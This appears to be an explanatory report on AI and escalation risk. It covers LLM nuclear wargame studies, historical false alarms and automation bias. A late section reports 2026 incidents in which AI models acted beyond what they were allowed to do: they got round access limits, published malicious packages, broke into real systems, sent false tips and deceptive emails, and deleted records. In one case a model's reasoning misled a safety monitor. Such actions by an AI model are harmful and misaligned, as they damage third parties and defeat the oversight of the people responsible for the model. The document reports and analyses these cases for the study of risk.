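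Signalling can mean only announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. At least one side reached the tactical level in 95% of games. But the scale ranks threats to destroy cities above strikes on military targets, so a model that threatened a city without firing anything would still count as having used tactical weapons. The true rate of nuclear use is therefore probably somewhat lower than 95%.

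GPT-5.2's 14% in the last column represents two all-out wars, neither of which it chose. In one game it chose a final warning, one step below all-out war, and in the other it chose several tactical nuclear strikes, three steps below. The accident rule turned both choices into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2's play was still unsafe, because it ordered the tactical strikes deliberately, and escalating that far leaves very little room for a mistake.

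Eight of the 30 options involved accommodation or withdrawal, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and the models used none of them in roughly 650 choices. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. Otherwise, they de-escalated only by using less force than before. Opponents seldom backed down when threatened. Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the other side reduced its level of force on the next turn after 27% of them.

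### What the rules rewarded

Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and it gained more when the gap in force was larger. A lead of five points won the game, and deaths did not count towards victory. A concession therefore nearly always lost ground, and no rule let both sides win by making peace.

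The briefings also encouraged escalation. One warned that allies would defect if the leader looked weak. In the game where Gemini chose all-out war, the briefing said that the enemy was about to launch and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini did roughly what the briefing recommended, though it could have doubted it. Given the same briefing in another game, Claude noted significant gaps in the intelligence and began by returning its forces to their starting positions.

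The rules cannot explain everything, because they were the same for all three models. GPT-5.2 and Claude each played only one game against itself, but the results were very different. GPT-5.2's game lasted 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Claude reached the nuclear options by turn 4, and its game was over by turn 7.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most:

| GPT-5.2 | Games without a deadline | Games with a deadline |
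|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Reached the tactical nuclear level | 17% | 100% |
| Highest level reached (median) | 175 | 900 |

GPT-5.2 showed restraint in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned to exploit that restraint. When there was a deadline, it attacked late, and opponents who expected restraint were unprepared. In one game, two countries competed for mining rights that would go to whoever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. Its reasoning was that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and it launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

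Nobody could retaliate after that strike because the game had ended. In a real crisis the other side would still have its missiles afterwards, so part of the deadline effect comes from the game ending at the deadline. The games with deadlines also had different stories, including some in which the leader's regime or the country's survival was at risk. Payne acknowledges that this makes it impossible to isolate the effect of time. The result is still useful in practice, because a company that tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have called it cautious.

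### One question at a time

For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 short scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. Of these, 76 concern escalation and the rest concern arms control or the spread of nuclear weapons. The team varied the country in each scenario and sometimes added sentences about the danger that country faced. They gave each model every version five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the model recommended one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

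The two nuclear options together made up between 8% and 23% of each model's answers. The lowest and highest shares came from two Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM respectively. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, while Claude never did. However, Gemini was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

The models often gave inconsistent answers to the same prompt. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. Some of the disagreement was minor, such as between threatening conventional force and using it. But on 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

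A calculation helps to show how much of this is chance. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear option in 20% of its answers. If it ignored the scenario and answered at random, its five answers would include both kinds on

1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵ ≈ 67% of prompts.

DeepSeek recommended nuclear threats in 20% of its answers and gave mixed advice on 42% of prompts. The second figure would be zero if the scenario fully determined its answer. Its advice clearly depended on the scenario, but also partly on chance.

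How often models recommended nuclear options also depended on the country they advised. They did so in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States in the same situations. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Many of the answers they examined for China, for example, cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear recommendations by four to eight percentage points for three models.

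A model's caution in a crisis did not reliably predict its other advice. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. The fixed answer options may have distorted the results, since a real adviser could suggest secret talks or ask for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers.

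### The same question in Japanese

The language of the question can also change the answer. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country called Alpha in the last round of a board game. Alpha has nuclear weapons. Its rival, Beta, has none and cannot retaliate. A launch destroys Beta and guarantees victory, and the instructions do not mention civilians or morality. The figures below are for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 30 runs in each case:

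| Alpha's position | Launches in English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Level with Beta | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Already winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese than in English when Alpha was already winning (13% of the time versus 53%), but it launched every time in French and Portuguese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language.

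Touchent then separated the language of the question from the language of the reasoning. When Claude Sonnet read the question in English and was told to reason in English, it launched 93% of the time, even though Alpha was already winning. When it read the same English question but was told to reason in Japanese, it launched 37% of the time. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts about the atomic bombings give the language different associations. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and the Japanese word for "Hiroshima" appears only once in 8,646 records of the models' reasoning. Claude also translated the prompts, so small differences in wording may have contributed.

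A less striking but possibly more important result is that an instruction with no bearing on strategy more than doubled Claude's launch rate in English. The rate was 40% without any instruction about language and 93% when Claude was told to reason in English, which it could have done anyway.

### Why the studies disagree

All three of the 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers to the benchmark, reached the tactical level in every one of Payne's deadline games, and launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs. Since the model was the same, most of the difference must come from the tasks.

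Part of the difference comes from the unit being counted. The benchmark counts answers, while Payne counts games, which contained about 31 choices on average. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include it. A low rate per answer can therefore produce a high rate per game, but this does not fully account for Payne's 95%, even if that figure is somewhat too high.

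The rest probably comes from the models' roles and incentives. Payne's models played leaders in a repeated contest that one side would win, and they had seen their opponent bluff and attack on earlier turns. Touchent's models were advisers, but their leaders expected them to win and there was no penalty for a launch. The benchmark's models gave a real country one piece of advice, with no score and no history. An official who asks a chatbot a question today is in a situation closer to the benchmark's. Payne's games are a better guide to what might happen if governments let AI systems manage a long confrontation, but only if those systems had similarly narrow goals.

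### How willing people are

People's answers also depend on who they are and how researchers ask. Reid Pauly's 2018 study of old American wargames found that officials and military officers were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Surveys find the public more willing. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and became much more willing when these would destroy a target more effectively than conventional weapons. Those who objected mainly feared setting a precedent that other countries might follow.

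A researcher writing in Lawfare describes survey experiments in the United States and India in which between 37% and 54% of people supported nuclear use. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so there was little fear of nuclear retaliation.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes how 2,957 Americans responded to an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States was going to win. They could continue the war or end it sooner with a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians. More people supported a strike when it would save more American soldiers, and support was significant even when it would save only 100. Participants later saw both strikes side by side. The study concludes that a strike people would otherwise find appalling can become acceptable as a "lesser evil" beside a much worse one. A list of military options could influence a president in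 the same way, whether an officer or an AI system wrote it.

Surveys may exaggerate how willing people are to use nuclear weapons. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios are fictitious and lack real political stakes. *Nuclear Shibboleths* accepts that researchers have gathered impressive evidence but argues that weak theory limits what this evidence can reveal about nuclear restraint. The same criticisms apply to the experiments on AI. A language model, like a survey respondent, can order a nuclear strike without having to live with the result.

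### More escalatory or less consistent

To show that AI escalates more than people do, researchers would have to give both the same crisis. Of these studies, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues did so. Payne, Touchent and Jensen's team had no human players. In Lamparth's study, the models were more aggressive than the experts in some ways and more careful in others, but the game had no nuclear weapons, and AI companies have long since replaced those models.

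On nuclear use, the surveys in the United States and India are most comparable to Touchent's board game, because in both the target had no nuclear weapons. The surveys found 37–54% support for nuclear use. When the game was played in English, the models' launch rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on whether Alpha was winning. Some models were more willing than the public and some less, but the comparison is rough because the models were playing a game that did not mention casualties. The evidence shows that several models will readily use nuclear weapons when their instructions reward winning and give little weight to the consequences, but it does not show that AI in general is more likely than people to escalate.

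The evidence that models are inconsistent is better, although it also lacks a comparison with people. If a single model recommends a strike in 40% of runs, nobody can know in advance which answer a leader will get. This differs from a survey in which 40% of respondents support a strike, because each of them may hold that view steadily, and a president's advisers usually know one another's views. Jensen and colleagues did not ask experts the same questions five times, so they cannot say whether experts would have been more consistent. Experts probably would have been, at least on whether to threaten nuclear war.

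A model's inconsistency can be dangerous even if its advice is, on average, no more forceful than a person's. Suppose that a model recommends a nuclear threat 10% of the time, at random, whatever the crisis. If staff ask it five times and pass on the most forceful answer, that recommendation will reach the leader in 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of crises. If they pass on the majority view instead, the figure falls below 1%. The same model can therefore make the advice leaders receive much more or less aggressive, depending on how staff choose among its answers.

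No one in these simulations read a model's recommendation and then decided what to do, so the studies did not test whether leaders would follow bad advice. Automation bias suggests that some would. To find out whether AI makes leaders' errors worse, researchers would need to run expert teams through the same simulated crisis, some with a model's advice and some without it.

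## Close calls and failures in systems already in use

In real incidents, unlike in the simulations, people had to decide whether to believe a machine's report. Some could have led to nuclear war, and in others people died because a crew believed something false.

### Three nuclear alarms

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The United States had told Moscow that its ships would signal this way, but officers from the Soviet submarines later said the message never reached them. The Americans did not know that B-59 carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, the batteries were running down, and the temperature on board had passed 45 °C. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on the submarine, later wrote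 that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. After talking to the political officer and to Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, Savitsky decided to surface.

In Orlov's account, the three officers consulted on whether to fire. The popular version has them vote, with Arkhipov alone refusing. Another Soviet submarine captain doubted that Savitsky gave the order. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov himself said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead, dazzled the men on the bridge with searchlights and fired their guns nearby. A captain could have taken this for an attack. In all these accounts, people misread each other's signals without any false warning from a machine, so a war that began this way would have had only human causes.

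On 9 November 1979, a computer caused a false alarm at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Screens there and at the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, and fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though President Carter was not on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of missiles, and concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false. A missile from Soviet territory would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine much less.

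The attack on the screens came from a training scenario. Officials later said that test data had got into the live system and that they could not reproduce the exact fault, though people often say that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. In another famous story, a 3 a.m. phone call about 2,200 incoming missiles woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. The 1979 alarm came mid-morning in Washington, so the call probably belongs to 3 June 1980, when a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused another false alarm.

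Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The software gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command post near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He knew that the system was new, and he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He reported a false alarm, although he later said he had been only about 50% sure. Ground radars, which could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon, then showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably triggered the warnings.

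Petrov had no power to launch Soviet missiles, though journalists sometimes describe him as the man who decided not to. His superiors could also have waited for the radars. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have used nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single system. Russia has an interest in saying so. The alarm also came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, when Soviet leaders were unusually afraid of an American attack. Petrov's judgement mattered, but several more people would have had to make mistakes before a war began.

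In 1979 and 1983, people caught a machine's error by checking its warning against independent evidence. NORAD's officers had the raw sensor data, and Petrov had his own idea of how a nuclear war would start. An AI adviser that combined every sensor into one conclusion could remove this check, because officers might not notice when satellites and radars disagreed.

### A crew that misread the data and a crew that believed it

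On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's computer system, Aegis, received the airliner's civilian transponder code and correctly tracked its climb. But an operator also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft still at the airport, and crew members began to report the airliner as an F-14 fighter. Some then reported that it was descending towards the ship. The airliner did not answer radio warnings. The captain, who had about four minutes to decide, fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

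The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis recorded the aircraft's height, speed and transponder code correctly, but that people had to work out from these what kind of aircraft it was. Kahn and colleagues go further than this finding supports when they write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. The ship's large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a smaller display during a gunfight. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort what they read. The airliner would have been saved if the crew had trusted the data more, and a better screen might also have saved it.

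The opposite failure happened in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An American battery of Patriot missiles, which can shoot down both aircraft and missiles, detected a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait. The software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars, and so a threat to the battery itself. The Tornado's automatic identification signal was not working, and the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado. Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 after the system wrongly reported a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

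| | USS Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot and Tornado, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system showed | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | A missile heading for the battery |
| What the crew believed | A fighter was attacking | A missile was attacking |
| Time to decide | About four minutes | About one minute |
| Was the system right? | Yes, on height and civilian code | No |
| People killed | 290 | 2 |

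A general instruction to trust the computer more, or to trust it less, would have helped only one of these crews. Both crews thought they would die if they waited. By the test for amplification, the Patriot software introduced a new error rather than enlarging one the crew had already made, and the crew had neither the time nor the information to catch it. British investigators found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than identifying false alarms, which would have encouraged automation bias.

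Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 flights. A system that rarely makes mistakes can therefore still kill people on its own side when real threats are rare.

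### A market crash that took minutes

In these military cases, a person could still have refused to fire. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automated systems reacted to one another faster than anyone could follow. American regulators later found that at 2:32 p.m. an investment company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

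High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts, then quickly sold them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. A program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume would sell about 9,000 contracts after a minute in which 100,000 changed hands. If firms traded the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 200,000, it would sell 18,000, even though no new buyers had arrived.

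The main American share index fell by about 9% on the day, much of it within minutes. At 2:45 p.m. the exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied and then recovered most of the loss within about 20 minutes. The selling program had followed its users' instructions exactly, though researchers still dispute how much it contributed to the fall. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders that had added to the pressure that day.

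The pause worked because one exchange could halt everyone's trades, and regulators could later cancel thousands of the worst ones. If two countries' automated defences began to react to each other, no equivalent body could halt both, and nobody could cancel a missile strike. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can escalate in ways none of their owners wants. It is much weaker evidence about how often this would happen in war, because armies do not fire thousands of times a second and their systems do not usually act without approval.

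### AI in the war against Iran

Armies now use software trained on data to recognise targets. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which combines images and other intelligence to find and identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American army corps with 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

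The American command for the Middle East reportedly used Maven extensively in the US-Israeli war against Iran. Kahn and colleagues, relying on press reports, describe such systems as a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of Iranian targets in a short time. By their account, Maven sent information to senior commanders, who made the decisions, so people remained in charge at least formally.

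These figures measure speed and volume, not how many targets were wrong, how long anyone spent checking each one, or how often a commander rejected one. We therefore cannot tell whether Maven made strikes more or less accurate. Even if it made them more accurate, the number of wrong strikes could still rise. Suppose an air force strikes 100 targets a day without AI and gets 3% of them wrong. If it strikes 1,000 a day with AI and gets 1% wrong, the error rate falls by two-thirds, but wrong strikes rise from 3 a day to 10.

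The time for review matters just as much. Suppose 20 people have to check 1,000 targets in a ten-hour shift, with one reviewer per target. They would have 12 minutes for each, which might be enough to confirm that a building is where the map shows it, but not to find out who moved in last month. An outside investigator would still need to obtain the real figures for Iran.

The facts are hard to establish in a similar dispute over Israel's use of Lavender, a system for searching records of suspected fighters, in the war in Gaza. Early reports said that reviewers had only seconds to approve each target Lavender suggested. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders decided in advance how much risk of a mistaken killing to tolerate, and the software applied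 their decision repeatedly.

Kahn and colleagues argue that the errors critics blame on decision-support systems are really human errors, unless operating procedures tell people to follow the advice without thinking. That exception may be wider than it sounds, because a commander who demands hundreds of targets a day may leave reviewers no time to question the advice, even without ordering them to follow it.

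### AI systems that acted on their own

In 2026 AI companies also reported harmful actions that nobody had requested. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of such action by its Claude models. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round restrictions on data that required a fee or an access code, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local governments. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal.

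On 18 July, a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent police a false tip through a form for information about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the start of the message: "I may have information regarding this case". The model left the name and contact fields empty, and the tip was marked as spam.

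Nobody was watching the process closely enough to stop it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*), 81 days after the tip. The company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

Four other incidents were more serious. In a September assessment, Anthropic describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, with no human messages between the models' actions.

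Claude Mythos 5 did the most harm. It found a disposable email address and used it to register with PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. It then published three versions of a malicious package, which fifteen systems installed. Mythos 5 used login details from one of those systems to get into a real security company's database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote, in its reasoning between actions, that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Its staff then re-ran the model from points in the record, altering the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model wrote more about possible harm but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to "biased reasoning",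 in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to "recklessness" in completing a task.

Mythos 5's written reasoning would also have misled one of the automated monitors that Anthropic later tested on the incident. The monitor treated the environment as simulated, as the reasoning claimed, and therefore found no real harm. This is close to automation bias, except that an automated system, rather than a person, relied on a machine's account of its actions. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably in tests.

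Other companies' models have done similar things. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that British government testers recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. In a separate test, OpenAI's models broke into a real website because it had the same name as the fictional company they were supposed to attack. One of Anthropic's incidents began with the same confusion, and Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded users' data and deleted records. Because the two companies' safeguards failed in almost the same way, a second supplier would not necessarily have provided an independent check.

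These were accidents rather than a loss of control. The models had instructions to hack something, they ran without the safeguards that protect ordinary users, and their operators could have ended each run by closing the connection. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, work with other AI systems or pursue any aim beyond the exercise. But the incidents are relevant to two of the three conditions for loss of control. People supplied the opportunity by mistake, and the models showed some propensity to use it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

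The remaining condition is capability, and one outside review attributes today's low risk mainly to models' lack of it. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but did not remove anything.

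A risk that is low because models are weak may rise as they improve. METR had much more access to Anthropic's data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which again found that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low. But METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research and development. If AI speeds up AI development, capabilities could grow faster than safeguards improve, weakening the main protection that METR identified.

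### What governments have promised

According to Jensen and colleagues, the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea have not. These promises would prevent the most direct danger, in which a machine launches missiles without human approval, but they would not stop people from acting on a machine's bad advice.

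The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 would not have broken such a promise, because people controlled the weapons both times. The danger was that they would believe a machine's false warning. To address this danger, a promise would have to cover warnings as well as launches. For instance, governments could agree that leaders must see evidence from at least two separate types of sensor directly, rather than through an AI summary. But other countries could not easily verify this, since they would need access to some of a nuclear power's most secret software.

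A system can also be under "human control" in only a very limited sense. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the leadership stopped responding. Those officers would still have made the final decision, but with almost no information except what came from the machines.

Rules for conventional weapons are weaker still. American policy requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it sets no minimum time for that judgment. The Patriot crew had a minute and could have declined to fire. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that urges governments to train users well enough to reduce automation bias. The West Point results give some support to that approach, but no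 treaty requires it.

In November 2026 governments agreed to hold UN talks on rules for autonomous weapons. A May 2025 draft from a UN expert group, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, already called for measures to detect and correct automation bias. Even a strict treaty might not cover systems like Maven if it applied only to weapons that select and attack targets without a person's approval.

### Why close calls do not give a probability

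Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated nuclear risk by counting close calls and guessing how likely each had been to end in war. Even the count is uncertain, because nothing in the alarms shows which ones qualify as close calls. A Senate report found that over 18 months in 1979 and 1980 the American warning system had produced 3,703 routine alarms, and that officers had formally evaluated 147 of its signals as possible attacks. Only a few of these became famous. A forecaster who counts all 147 as close calls will assign each a much lower chance of ending in war than one who counts only two or three.

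We also cannot observe how close a particular incident came to war. In Petrov's case, war would have required him to report an attack, his superiors to believe him before radar could show that no missiles were coming, and the leadership to order a launch. Suppose the chance that he would report an attack was 50%, his own figure. If the chances of the later steps were 10% and 5%, the chance of war was 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If they were 50% and 40%, it was 10%. The second result is 40 times the first, but both fit everything we know about the incident.

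The calculation becomes harder if several checks can fail for the same reason. Imagine two officers who each accept a false alarm 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both accept it 1% of the time. But suppose that one alarm in ten comes during an international crisis, when each officer is wrong half the time, and that each is wrong only 5.6% of the time otherwise. Each officer's average is still 10%, but the chance that both are wrong rises to

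0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.056² ≈ 2.8%

Nearly all of that risk comes from the crises. The 1979 alarm did not occur during a military standoff, so NORAD's quick recovery is weak evidence of how officers would have responded to the same alarm on 27 October 1962.

Incidents also lead to changes in the systems where they occur. After 1979 the US military built a separate facility for testing its warning software, which should have made a repeat less likely. An old failure is therefore an unreliable guide to today's risk, because engineers have since repaired some faults and may have introduced others.

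The rate of Anthropic's incidents depends on which records we count. The company first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity exercises in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found six runs in which Claude broke into real systems, or one in 23,500. In August it found a seventh run, from January, in records that the first search had missed, so the number of incidents also depends on how thoroughly people look. It then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no other cases as serious, for a rate of seven in 481 million, or roughly one in 69 million. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, and we can't use either to predict what would happen if someone connected the same models to a power grid.
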